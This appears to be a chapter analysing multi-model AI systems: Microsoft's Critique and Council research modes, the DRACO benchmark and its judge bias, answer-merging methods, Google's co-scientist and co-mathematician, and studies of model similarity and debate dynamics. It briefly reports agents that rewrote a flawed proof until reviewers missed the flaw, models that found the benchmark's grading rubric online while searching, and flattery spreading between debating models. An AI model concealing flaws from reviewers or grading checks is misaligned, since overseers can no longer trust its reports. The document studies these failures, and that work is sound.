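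Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork Now Available in the Frontier Program* says that OpenAI's GPT writes the draft and Anthropic's Claude reviews it. The launch post describes the rubric as a way to keep the reviewer from becoming a second author, but a reviewer that writes the final version can still change it substantially.

In Council, the second mode, GPT and Claude each write a complete report at the same time. A judge model reads both reports and adds a summary of where they agree, where they differ and which findings appear in only one.

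Suppose a user asks how large the European heat pump market is. One model finds €8 billion and the other finds €12 billion, because only the second figure includes installation. In Critique, the draft gives €8 billion, and the reviewer may keep that figure, replace it or explain the difference. If the reviewer only picks one, the user never learns that the models found different figures. In Council, each report keeps its own figure, and the summary should point out the gap. The user then has to read two reports and find out why the figures differ.

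Neither mode seems to have changed much since launch. Critique was originally the default when users left model selection on automatic, but by September 2026 Microsoft was telling users on its help page to select it from a menu. It was still open only to members of Frontier, Microsoft's early-access program, and only if the customer's administrator had allowed Anthropic's models. In August, Microsoft listed the same conditions for Council.

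### How DRACO grades a report

Microsoft's evidence for Critique comes from a benchmark called DRACO, short for Deep Research Accuracy, Completeness and Objectivity. In *DRACO*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe how they built the benchmark. Nine of the ten researchers work at Perplexity, an AI search company that sells its own deep research system, and the tenth is at Harvard.

The tasks began as requests from Perplexity users who were dissatisfied with the answers they got in the autumn of 2025. A model removed personal details and made the requests more specific and usually broader. The final set has 100 tasks in ten domains, including law, medicine, finance and shopping.

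Specialists then wrote a rubric for each task with help from a model, and other experts reviewed it. If Perplexity's own system scored above 90%, the task went back for revision. The finished rubrics have 39 criteria on average. About half concern facts, and the rest cover depth of analysis, presentation and citations.

A model acts as the judge and decides whether the report meets each criterion. Every criterion has a weight, which is negative if it describes a mistake. The score is

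(sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the positive weights),

with anything below zero counted as zero. Suppose a rubric has three desirable points worth 10, 10 and 5, and one mistake worth −20. A report that makes the first two points and avoids the mistake scores 20/25, or 80%. If it also makes the mistake, it scores 0%. Real penalties can be much larger, down to −500 for dangerous medical recommendations.

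However, an average task has 20.5 factual criteria, and only 0.4 of them carry such penalties for something false. The factual score therefore mostly measures whether a report contains the facts the experts expected. An invented figure that nobody foresaw may not lower the report's score unless it breaks a more general rule in the rubric. So a reviewer like Critique's, which looks for gaps to fill, can raise the score even if it misses false statements.

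The choice of judge makes a large difference. Zhong and colleagues graded the same systems with three different models.

| System | GPT-5.2 as judge | Gemini 3 Pro as judge | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's system, with Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.4% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with search | 42.7% | 59.8% | 70.1% |
| Google's system | 37.8% | 59.0% | 61.4% |
| OpenAI's system, with o3 | 31.7% | 52.1% | 49.4% |
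| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 31.9% | 46.7% | 58.7% |

They describe the ranking as stable, and the top places are stable. But OpenAI's system beats Claude Opus 4.5 by 5.4 points when Gemini is the judge and trails it by 9.3 points when Claude is the judge. This reversal would fit the tendency of models to favor their own text, although a single case can't prove it.

Machine grading of reports can still be useful. The evaluator in *CompareDR* (2026), which combines separate quality checks with direct comparisons between reports, agreed with 69 of 80 human preferences. DRACO's judges work differently, so this result supports machine grading in general rather than any particular DRACO score.

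### What Microsoft's result shows

Microsoft ran Critique on all 100 tasks with GPT-5.2 as the judge and took the other systems' scores from the original study. Critique scored 7.0 points higher than the best of them, Perplexity Deep Research with Claude Opus 4.6, which had scored 50.4%. Microsoft reports the lead as 13.88%, which is relative to Perplexity's score (7.0/50.4). With Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, the same 7.0 points would be a lead of only 9.9%, because Perplexity's score was higher under that judge.

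The lead has a standard error of 1.9 points, for a 95% interval of roughly 3.3 to 10.7, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the comparison is between two whole products that differ in their search tools, instructions and drafting models, as well as in whether a second model reviews the draft.

Microsoft's comparison of Critique with Researcher using a single model is a better test of the review step. Critique scored 3.33 points higher on breadth and depth of analysis, 3.04 higher on presentation and 2.58 higher on factual accuracy. It was significantly better in eight of the ten domains.

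The largest gain on any part of the rubric was 3.33 points, so the overall score should have risen by no more than about that. Single-model Researcher must then have scored around 54% or higher, already above Perplexity's 50.4%. At least half of Critique's 7-point lead over Perplexity therefore seems to come from the rest of the product.

Microsoft's launch post reports no test in which a model reviewed its own draft. Claude may have helped because it picks up different things from GPT or because it is better at this kind of writing, or any second pass with the same rubric might have worked as well. The last explanation is plausible because Critique's rubric includes completeness and good citations, both of which raise DRACO scores.

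To separate these explanations, Microsoft would need to have GPT review its own draft in a fresh session with the same rubric. It would also need to run Claude alone with as many tokens as both models use together. The result shows that this review step improves Researcher's reports on DRACO, but it gives no reason to think that the reviewer has to come from another developer.

### Merging a model with itself

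OpenRouter, which sells access to models from many developers, used DRACO to run a same-model test of merging reports rather than reviewing them. Thomas describes the company's system in *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Fusion*. Several models research the question separately. A judge model then lists where they agree or contradict each other, what only some of them covered and what they all seem to have missed. Finally, a model uses this list to write one answer.

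| Arrangement | DRACO score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 alone | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 60.0% |
| Two runs of Opus 4.8, merged | 65.5% |
| Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, merged | 67.6% |
| Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, merged | 68.3% |

Opus 4.8 wrote the final answer in all three merged versions. Merging two of its own runs raised its score by 6.7 points, and replacing one of them with a GPT-5.5 run added another 2.1. So about three quarters of the gain over Opus alone came without a second model. Thomas gives no margins of error, and with 100 tasks, a 2.1-point difference could easily be chance.

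It makes sense that a second run of the same model helps here, because a research agent chooses its own searches. Two runs bring back different documents, and the merged report can draw on both. In a debate over an exam question, all the copies start with the same information.

The single runs were also allowed less tool use than the merged ones. Every model had a fixed limit, and Thomas suspects that Opus would have scored better with a higher limit. One long run might therefore have achieved part of the gain from merging two.

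An earlier version of the test shows how much a panel's measured gain depends on the single-model baseline. In May 2026, *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Model Fusion* (Thomas, 2026) reported that three inexpensive models scored 63.8% together, nearly 22 points above the 42.0% that the best of them scored alone. In the June version, with Opus 4.8 now writing the final answer, the same three models scored 64.7% together. But one of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 60.3% alone, up from 40.6% in May. The panel's lead over its best member shrank to 4.4 points, almost entirely because DeepSeek's score rose. Between the two versions, the models gained a tool for running commands, which may be part of the reason.

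OpenRouter also discovered that its models were finding DRACO's grading rubric online while they searched, so it blocked those pages before producing the June results. Microsoft's launch post does not mention a similar precaution.

### Variety and quality

*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) helped establish the idea of merging several models' answers. The main version of the method has three layers.

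1. Six open models each answer the request.
2. Each of the six receives all the answers and writes a new one. The instructions warn that some of the information may be biased or wrong.
3. An aggregator reads the six new answers and writes the final one.

They tested this on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 realistic requests. A judge based on GPT-4 compares each answer with one that GPT-4 wrote earlier, and the score is the share of comparisons won, adjusted for answer length. The mixture scored 65.1%, while GPT-4o, a stronger model than any of the six, scored 57.5%. But the mixture made 13 model calls per request, compared with one for GPT-4o.

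A smaller test separates the effect of having more answers from the effect of using different models. With two layers, the aggregator scored 47.8% when it read one answer, 56.7% when it read six from the same model, and 61.3% when it read one from each of six models. About two thirds of the gain came from having more answers, and the rest came from using different models.

Even that third depends on which model supplies the repeated answers. The 56.7% appears to be the score for Qwen1.5-110B, since Wang and colleagues list the same score for it elsewhere. In that list, a stronger model, WizardLM, scores 63.8% when it supplies the answers, higher than the mixture of six.

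In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) proposed Self-MoA, a method that merges repeated answers from the best available model. Merging six answers from WizardLM scored 65.7% on AlpacaEval, compared with 59.1% for merging one answer each from WizardLM and five weaker models. Alone, WizardLM scored 53.1% and the other five scored between 25.4% and 43.9%.

The name is slightly misleading for this result, because Qwen1.5-110B merged answers that a different model had written. Critique similarly has one model rewrite another's work. When Li, Lin and colleagues used a single model for both writing and merging, testing two versions of a Gemma model, the gains over one answer were only 1.8 and 2.6 points. Both versions already scored above 70%, so there was less room for improvement.

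They then measured how much quality and variety each contribute. For about 70 combinations of small models and sampling settings, they calculated the average accuracy of the answers going into the merge (q) and how different those answers were (d). The measure of difference, called the Vendi score, estimates how many genuinely distinct answers a set contains. They fitted the equation

accuracy after merging = α × q + β × d + γ,

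with q and d measured in standard deviations, so that α and β are comparable.

| Test | Gain from one standard deviation more quality (α) | Gain from one standard deviation more variety (β) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 2.6 points | 1.8 points |
| CRUX (predicting what code does) | 4.5 points | 1.4 points |
| MATH (competition problems) | 4.7 points | 2.8 points |

Quality and variety both help, but quality helps more. A change that lowers quality by one standard deviation has to raise variety by about 3.2 standard deviations on CRUX, or 1.4 on MMLU, to compensate. These are averages over mixtures of three small models, and the researchers created some of the variety by making the models' word choices more random, so the exact ratios may not hold elsewhere.

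A second model should therefore be about as good as the first. Li, Lin and colleagues merged 30 answers from one small model on MMLU, then added a different model. A model of similar ability raised accuracy by around 2%, while one about 5% weaker lowered it by more than 1.5%. OpenRouter's results look similar. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 had nearly equal scores and worked well together. In May, adding Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored far lower alone, changed the panel's score from 66.0% to 65.9%.

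As with mixed panels in debate, mixing models partly makes up for not knowing which one suits the task. Li, Lin and colleagues combined all three tests into one, and each of their models was best at a different part. Merged answers from the best single model averaged 59.7%, and the best mixture did slightly better at 60.0%. Choosing the right model for each part gave 62.7%.

### Two other councils

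Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released a similar product before Microsoft's Council. His LLM Council, released in November 2025, is a small program that anyone can run on their own computer. Language Log's *LLM Council* quotes his description, and VentureBeat lists the original models as GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.

1. All four models answer the question separately.
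2. Each model reads the others' answers without knowing who wrote them, and ranks them by accuracy and insight.
3. A "chairman" model, at first Gemini 3, reads the question, the answers and the rankings, and writes the final response.

Hiding the names guards against the bias that labels cause in debates. But a model may still recognise its own style, and the chairman in the original setup belonged to the same family as one of the candidates. The rankings are also a kind of vote, so if three models share a misconception, they may all put the correct answer last.

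In Perplexity's Model Council, from February 2026, several models answer the same question separately, and another model combines their answers into one response that marks where they agree and differ. There is no ranking step. The design falls between Microsoft's two modes because the reader gets a single answer but can still see some of the disagreement.

### What a reader gains from visible disagreement

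On the DRACO benchmark, the best system scored 90.3% on presentation but only 67.9% on factual accuracy. *The AI Deep Research Race Has a New Leaderboard*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, observes that non-specialists find errors hardest to notice in well-presented work. If a second report gives a different figure, they can see which figure to check.

Suppose two reports cover the same 100 figures, and each report gets 20 wrong. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64 figures, only one is right on 32, and both are wrong on 4. When both are wrong, assume they give the same wrong figure 60% of the time, the rate Kim, Garg and colleagues found on one leaderboard. The reports then disagree on about 34 figures. A reader who looks up all of those and trusts the rest ends up with two or three errors instead of 20.

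Agreement is less reassuring if the errors are correlated. If both reports are wrong on 12 figures instead of 4, for example, they disagree on only about 21. The reports look more trustworthy than in the first case and the reader has less to check, but about seven wrong figures go undetected because the reports agree on them, three times as many as before.

In a merged answer, the aggregator has to settle these disagreements. It may do this better than a busy reader would if it can look up the sources again, but it may do no better than chance if it can only compare the two texts. In the first case above, where only one report is right on each of 32 figures, picking the right one half the time gives 64 + 16 = 80 correct figures, the same as a single report. The reader also loses the list of figures to check. vLLM's *Beyond One Model* (2026), which promotes a rival merging system, points out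 that a hosted service can also conceal which models took part, whereas vLLM's own system records them.

Agreement between research reports can mislead even when very different models wrote them. Both reports may cite the same article, or two articles that repeat one press release, which leaves the reader with only one piece of evidence. In the lease example, two research agents that both quoted the main text and missed the annex would agree on two months' notice, and Council's summary would list this as a point of agreement. OpenRouter's judge looks for blind spots, but it has to find them from the reports alone.

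A reader can partly guard against this by checking whether the reports reached the same conclusion from different original sources. This check is harder with Critique, because its reviewer starts from the first model's draft and, according to Microsoft, mostly makes better use of the sources already there. Council's two models search separately, so their agreement can be real confirmation.

How much Council helps depends on whether people open the sources when it flags a difference or just choose the report they prefer. DRACO can't measure this, because it grades one report at a time, without readers. Microsoft's launch post gives scores for Critique but none for Council. The debates about COVID-19 claims offer some indirect support for showing people both sides, but the advocates in those debates argued directly against each other over a single claim, while Council's readers receive two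 long reports that may differ on dozens of points. A suitable test would give some people a merged report and others the two originals with a summary, then compare how many errors each group catches and how long it takes.

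## Groups of agents proposing and testing new ideas

Research tools like Microsoft's mostly collect what people have already found out. Other groups of agents try to produce new ideas, such as a drug worth testing or a way to prove a theorem. As with research reports, there is no list of answers to vote on, so the group has to write its own candidates and pick the promising ones. A laboratory or a mathematician then has to check whether they work. If one does, the reason may be the exchange between the agents, good selection or just the number of attempts.

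### A hypothesis in Google's AI co-scientist

Gottweis and colleagues at Google first described their AI co-scientist in February 2025 and published the latest account in *Nature* in May 2026. Google DeepMind (2026) then opened the system to individual researchers through an experimental tool called Hypothesis Generation. The agents all run on Google's Gemini models but have different jobs.

Suppose a scientist asks for an existing drug that might slow liver scarring. Here is how a made-up hypothesis would move through the system.

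1. One agent searches the literature and simulates a debate between experts. It proposes a certain cancer drug, because the drug blocks an enzyme that scar-forming cells need.
2. A reviewing agent looks for earlier work on the web, thinks through the experiment step by step and checks the assumptions. It objects that the usual dose may harm healthy liver cells.
3. A ranking agent compares the hypothesis with its rivals, two at a time. For the leading hypotheses it simulates a debate of several turns, and for weaker ones it makes a single comparison.
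4. Another agent writes a revised version with a lower dose and a second drug. This version joins the tournament as a new entry, so a bad revision can't replace a good original.
5. A final agent collects the criticisms that keep coming up and passes them to the other agents for the next cycle. At the end, it summarizes the leading hypotheses and suggests experiments.

The "debate" here involves less exchange between separate agents than it did in the exam experiments. In steps 1 and 3, one model may write all the speakers' lines, which is closer to a model reasoning at length than to separate agents revising their answers. Most of the exchange between agents happens when one reads another's review or revises its hypothesis.

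### How the tournament rates ideas

The tournament uses Elo ratings, the chess system that Khan and colleagues applied to advocates. The difference between two ratings gives the expected result of a match:

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400)).

After the match, A's rating changes by K × (result − expected score). The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K determines how far one match can move a rating. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

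If hypothesis A has a rating of 1,200, its rival B has 1,300, and K is 32, then A's expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^0.25), or 0.36. If the ranking agent prefers A, A gains 32 × (1 − 0.36), about 20.5 points, and B loses as many. If it prefers B, the favorite, B gains only about 11.5 points and A loses as many.

*EvoScientist* (2026) describes another research system with an Elo tournament, in which ideas compete on novelty, feasibility, relevance and clarity. Its designers chose pairwise comparisons because they can produce a stable ranking from noisy judgments and don't require the judge to use a consistent scale. This makes sense, since a model may be able to pick the better of two ideas even when it can't reliably score either one out of ten.

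Repeating the comparisons removes noise but not bias, just as voting can't correct an error that all the voters share. A judge that favors technical detail may make the same mistake every time. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) warns that debate scores, Elo tournaments and reviewer agents are all forms of one model grading another. The ratings are also relative, so the top-rated idea in a pool can still be bad.

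### The laboratory tests

Because of this weakness, the most valuable evidence about the co-scientist comes from outside the tournament, where researchers tested its ideas in three areas of biomedicine.

The first was acute myeloid leukemia, a blood cancer. The system suggested existing drugs that doctors do not normally use against it, and the researchers tested some of them on leukemia cells in the laboratory, alone and in combination. Several inhibited the cells at concentrations that could be suitable for patients. The result is early, and the researchers say the drugs need rigorous preclinical and clinical evaluation, according to Nature Asia (2026).

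The system proposed new drug targets for liver scarring. The researchers tested compounds aimed at these targets on organoids, small pieces of human liver tissue grown in the laboratory. The compounds reduced scarring and helped liver cells regenerate.

In the third test, microbiologists at Imperial College London asked the co-scientist how certain mobile pieces of DNA reach many different species of bacteria. They had already found the answer but had not yet published it. The DNA travels in a virus-like shell that can pick up tails from different viruses, and the tail determines which bacteria the DNA can enter. The co-scientist's top-ranked hypothesis matched this finding.

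In all three cases, people chose the questions, supplied background, decided which suggestions to test and ran the experiments. Google calls the design "scientist in the loop", meaning that researchers regularly use their judgment to direct the system, according to Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026). *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) concludes that such evidence supports only the claim that the system "generated candidates that received in vitro support in expert-guided settings".

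Even that claim is hard to judge without a comparison, because many substances kill cancer cells in a dish. If half the drugs an oncologist might have picked would pass the same test, two successes out of four would be no achievement. The laboratory results also can't show what the debates contributed, because the researchers didn't test hypotheses from a version of the system without debates. As a simple control, Gemini could write the same number of hypotheses separately, and the same experts could choose which of them to test in the laboratory.

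### How new the ideas were

In the bacteria test, the Imperial group gave the system its own 2023 paper on how these pieces of DNA use virus tails. This weakens what looks like the best evidence of originality, although the system could not have looked up the unpublished answer. At the time of the paper, the group thought that the DNA could only take tails from viruses infecting the same cell. The co-scientist went past that limit and combined facts that were already available. This is useful, and scientists do it all the time, but it is a smaller step than inventing the mechanism from nothing.

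Ars Technica describes the drug hypotheses as largely straightforward, of the form "this drug will work for that". There are many drugs and many diseases, so a system that sorts through the combinations can save a laboratory a lot of time even if it produces no surprising ideas. This task depends more on broad search and good selection than on debate.

*Nature* published a paper on a second system, Robin, on the same day. Robin was built by the nonprofit FutureHouse, uses OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, and can also analyze data from certain kinds of experiments. According to Nature Asia, it suggested drug candidates that nobody had proposed before for dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. It then proposed follow-up studies, which pointed to possible new drug targets. These studies gave Robin new evidence that more discussion among its agents could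 not have supplied. Robin and the co-scientist differ in too many ways for a comparison to show whether using two developers' models helps.

### Dividing up a mathematical problem

In mathematics, an expert can check an idea by reading the proof. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn et al., 2026) describes a Google system that also runs on Gemini but divides its work more like a research group. A coordinating agent agrees on goals with a mathematician and assigns them to separate workstreams. Each workstream has its own coordinator, which can call on other agents to search the literature, write programs or attempt a proof. A workstream can finish only when every reviewer agent has approved its report. If it can't satisfy them, the system shows the mathematician a warning.

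One early user, Marc Lackenby, asked about an open problem in group theory. Mathematicians can describe a group by a list of relations, and the problem is whether every finite group has a finite description in which removing any one relation would make the group infinite. The system set up one workstream to prove this and another to disprove it.

In the work that led to the solution, an agent first searched by computer for descriptions without this property and found two. That did not settle the question, because a group can have several descriptions, so the coordinator planned to stop with a sharper conjecture. A reviewer then noticed a method that might prove the original statement. The coordinator wrote up a proof instead, but a reviewer found a gap in it. Lackenby read the criticism, realized he could fill the gap, and completed the proof with the system's help.

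This case is better evidence for exchange than the laboratory results, because Zheng and colleagues traced who contributed what. The reviewer supplied an idea the workstream had not been pursuing, and its later objection showed Lackenby where to look. However, a fresh attempt at the problem might have found the same method without any exchange. This is also a single success that the developers chose to present, and they say other users found the system less effective.

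Reviews could also go wrong in two ways. Sometimes an agent that couldn't fix an argument kept rewriting it until the reviewers no longer noticed the flaw. Zheng and colleagues call this false consensus. It is worse than open disagreement because a human reader may miss the flaw too. In other cases the agents never agreed, and their reasoning got worse with each round of revision.

### The benchmark score

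Zheng and colleagues also report that the co-mathematician solved 23 of 48 problems (48%) on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organization Epoch AI. Its underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had scored 19%. Epoch entered the problems itself, so the developers could not see them. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), whose author helped write the Tier 4 problems, describes them as work for a professional mathematician or a very gifted graduate student, and notes that OpenAI funded the benchmark.

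Zheng and colleagues credit the improvement to the parallel workstreams, compulsory reviews and tools. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had a token limit, while the group had none and could work for up to 48 hours. The two also had different tools, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the 29-point gain came from the exchange between agents.

The examples they give from a separate set of 100 problems suggest that tools contributed a lot. In one, the group turned a tiling problem into a form that an existing logic program could solve. In another, it looked up the exact wording of a theorem. Reviewers were decisive only in the third, where they caught errors like those other models had made.

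The group solved three problems that no earlier system had solved, and missed two that at least one had. Its lead may not last, because scores on FrontierMath have risen quickly before. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50*, AI scored only 2% when Epoch launched the benchmark in December 2024. Scores on the first three tiers were not expected to pass 5%, but within months they reached 10% to 25%, and Epoch added the harder Tier 4. A group's lead over its underlying model can soon be out of date, so anyone choosing a group should also compare it with the newest single model.

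### Do different models have different ideas?

Adding more models to a group will not help much if they tend to have the same ideas. As noted earlier, different models often make the same mistakes on factual questions. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) looked for similar overlap in models' responses to requests with many good answers.

They took 100 such requests from real conversations with chatbots and collected 50 responses to each from every model. Their main results cover 25 models. A program turned each response into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the vectors were. Responses with the same meaning score close to 1, while randomly paired responses to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

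When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its responses had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a set of slim iPhone cases, and two versions of Qwen produced exactly the same motto for a self-help page. Jiang and colleagues warn that a group of different models may not bring real variety.

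The best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. Most responses compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated this test with 15 newer models from three developers. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the 750 responses and weavers in 13.6%. Sculptors, pickpockets, trains and glaciers also appeared. In the responses that the original researchers collected from 43 models, 90.2% used rivers and only 3.3% used weaving. So the responses were concentrated on one idea, with many rare alternatives rather than a second large group. Of the 12 subjects they tried, time also produced unusually repetitive responses.

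Their more important objection is that two answers to one request share a topic and usually a format, so they will score as similar even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues measured pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. The typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some repetition remains after accounting for this baseline. Neither study measured how similar people's answers to the same requests would be.

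Jiang and colleagues have since revised their paper to call the randomly paired responses a reference for the scale rather than a proper baseline. A well-chosen second model may still add some variety. The least similar pairs of models had an average similarity of 0.71, about the same as two answers with different ideas, while responses from a single model were usually more alike. Changing the prompt is easier and may also work, since Schaeffer and colleagues found that it reliably made responses more varied.

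Jiang and colleagues also had 25 people rate each response in a set. Model judges matched the human ratings less well when people's tastes differed, even if the responses were of similar quality overall. This is a problem for tournaments that select stories or research ideas. An entry that a few readers love and the rest dislike may be what the group was meant to find, but a judge with one fixed idea of quality could eliminate it early.

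### Whether discussion produces more variety

In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents write more than 10,000 research proposals on 20 topics. In each session, agents with different personas discussed a topic and produced one final proposal. The researchers ran 50 sessions per topic for each type of group and measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates the number of distinct ideas. The score matched human judgments of variety in 87% of comparisons.

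Groups of early-career researchers without a leader produced the most varied proposals, with a variety score of 8.08. Groups of experts from different fields had the lowest score, 4.65, although their roles should have brought in different perspectives. The experts' proposals received a higher overall quality rating, 8.50 out of 10 compared with 7.88. A user who needs one solid proposal might prefer the experts, while one who can test several would probably be better off with the early-career groups.

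Seniority alone did not reduce variety. When all the agents discussed as equals, senior personas produced more varied proposals than junior ones. Chen, Tong and colleagues attribute the reduced variety to the combination of expertise and hierarchy. They found the same ranking of group types when they mixed different models, so how the groups were organized still mattered. This comparison between groups does not show whether a mixed group does better than repeated attempts by one model.

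Larger groups produced only slightly more distinct ideas. The Vendi score, which estimates the number of distinct ideas, was about 3.1 for three agents (1.03 per agent) and about 3.3 for seven (0.47 per agent).

Other studies are more favorable. *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation* (2025) found that more agents, longer exchanges and more varied personas each increased the diversity of ideas. This fits the result above if each new agent still adds something, but less than the one before. More varied critics also made the final proposals more feasible, which suggests that different perspectives may help most when agents are looking for faults.

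*AI for Auto-Research* (2026) reports that VirSci, a simulated community of scientists, scored 5.24 for novelty, compared with 4.94 for a single-agent system. VirSci did best with eight agents talking for five rounds, which is a lot of extra work for a gain of 0.3. A fair comparison would let the single agent write as many ideas as the same budget allows and submit its best. The paper also reports that three rounds of criticism and revision are often enough.

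### Attempts, selection and exchange

Making more attempts helps when there is a good way to score them. The survey *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025) compares search methods that use one model. A method that evaluated about 250 candidates scored 9.9 to 13.8, and one that evaluated about 300 and searched more deeply scored 12.5 to 15.6. But the gains depend on the quality of the scoring, and the search can only find ideas the model is able to produce. The survey suggests that models with different specialties could widen the range of ideas. This is plausible, but these results don't test it.

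A simple calculation shows why selection matters. Suppose that 5 of every 100 hypotheses are worth pursuing. A set of 20 independent hypotheses has a 64% chance of including at least one good one, but one picked at random still has only a 5% chance of being good. Suppose a reviewer then reads 100 hypotheses and passes 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. It will pass 4 good and 19 bad, raising the share of good hypotheses from 5% to 17%. A second, independent reviewer with the same error rates would raise it to 46%. If the second reviewer is a copy of the first and makes the same errors, it will pass the same 23 hypotheses, and the laboratory will still have to test them all.

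The evidence that exchange itself helps is mainly individual stories like Lackenby's, where a reviewer's remark changed the direction of the work. Those stories are credible, and criticism may lead to ideas that no first draft would contain. To find out how often this happens, researchers would need to run the same models on the same budget with and without the exchange, select results the same way, and have them tested by experiment or judged by experts who don't know which are which. For fiction, the judges would have to be readers with varied tastes.

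For now, it is safer to have agents write down their ideas before they see one another's, because early discussion may narrow the range and independent drafts require no extra resources. Critics can then critique the drafts. Rejected versions are worth keeping, since Lackenby's proof developed from one that a reviewer had marked as wrong.

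## Long conversations on questions without an agreed answer

No experiment can settle whether the death penalty is just or who was to blame for a family quarrel, so researchers cannot measure how often a group of models answers such questions correctly. They have instead studied how the conversation develops, which model influences the other, and whether the group reaches a different verdict than a single model would.

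### Where a model ends up with a copy of itself

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics, including zoos, school uniforms and the death penalty. They instructed one model to support the proposal and the other to oppose it, and each debate lasted 20 turns. Some debates were between copies of the same model and others were between different models. Most of the models were small or inexpensive, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

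In mathematics, an *attractor* is a set of states that a system settles into from many different starting points. To look for something similar in conversations, Ko and Geiping represented each reply's meaning as a vector of 384 numbers. They subtracted the average of all replies on the same topic, so that the remaining differences would reflect how a model talks rather than the topic. They treated a model's last reply as its endpoint.

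The debates between copies started out alike, but over 20 turns each model drifted to a region of its own. This also happened when neither agent had a side to defend. Ko and Geiping ran selected debates three times, and each debate ended in a similar place every time. So these models seem to have tendencies that come to dominate a long conversation, however it opens.

"Attractor" is a loose description, though, because the regions are wide. Replies on different topics moved closer together by the last turn for only three of the eight models. Ko and Geiping also report a separation score above 1 for every model, which they take as a sign that each region stands apart from its nearest neighbor. But the score can never fall below 1, and two models with identical regions would score 2. This is because it divides the average squared distance between two models' endpoints by the spread of one model's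 endpoints, and that distance already includes the spread.

The centers of the regions differ. For Gemini Flash and its nearest neighbor, GPT-4o mini, the squared distance between the centers is about 0.08, while the spreads around them are 0.07 and 0.14. The difference between these two models is therefore about as large as the variation within each.

### Which models lead and which follow

To measure what a partner does, Ko and Geiping compare two distances for each topic. One is the distance between the models' endpoints when each debates a copy of itself, and the other is the distance when they debate each other. They define *pair contraction* as

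C = 1 − (distance after debating each other) / (distance after debating copies).

Suppose the endpoints lie on a line. When each model debates its own copy, model A ends at 0 and model B at 10. When they debate each other, A ends at 1 and B at 7. The distance between them shrinks from 10 to 6, so C = 1 − 6/10 = 0.4. A has moved a tenth of the way toward B, and B has moved three tenths of the way toward A. The difference between these two fractions, 0.2, is A's *dominance* over B.

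Average contraction over the 17 pairings was 23.6%, but it varied widely.

| Pair | Contraction | Leading model and its dominance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano | 68.0% | GPT-4o mini, 0.36 |
| GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash | 52.7% | GPT-4o mini, 0.25 |
| Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash | 36.6% | Claude Haiku, 0.48 |
| Claude Haiku and GPT-4o mini | 32.2% | Claude Haiku, 0.51 |
| Qwen 3.5 and Gemini Flash | 17.2% | Qwen 3.5, 0.40 |
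| Claude Haiku and Nemotron | 4.0% | Claude Haiku, 0.54 |
| Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash | −1.3% | Gemini Flash, 0.33 |

Claude Haiku led all five of its partners, though its lead over Qwen was only 0.04. On average it moved 27% of the way toward a partner, less than any other model. GPT-4.1 nano moved the most, 67%, but it appears only once in the published list of pairs, with GPT-4o mini. Nemotron, a small open model from Nvidia, moved 59%.

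Some of this contraction probably comes from a shared topic rather than from influence. Two replies at the end of one conversation respond to each other, so they are likely to be about the same point, while two separate debates about zoos may end on different points, such as conservation and cruelty. Models that debated each other would then give more similar final replies than models that debated their own copies, even if neither partner affected the other's habits.

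The size of the pull is also hard to interpret because the models moved sideways by about 0.8 of the distance between their original endpoints. Three unrelated points equally far apart would give a pull of 0.5 and a sideways drift of 0.87, close to several of the reported averages. Comparing two partners is more informative. Random variation should make a model with more scattered endpoints look easier to move, yet Claude Haiku moved less than GPT-4o mini or Gemini Flash even though its endpoints are more scattered than theirs.

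### Style and opinion

Ko and Geiping then had another model, GPT-OSS-20B, score the replies from 0 to 1 on traits such as agreement, flattery and rebuttal. Claude Haiku commented most on the conversation itself, scoring 0.33 when it debated a copy of itself, followed by Qwen at 0.12. Grok agreed least and rebutted most. Nemotron used very forceful language but agreed often (0.84) and almost never rebutted (0.03).

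Some of these habits spread from one model to another. Models paired with Claude Haiku commented more on the conversation than they did with copies of themselves, and models paired with GPT-4o mini or Qwen became more flattering. These changes are easier to interpret than the distances because a reader can see them in the transcripts.

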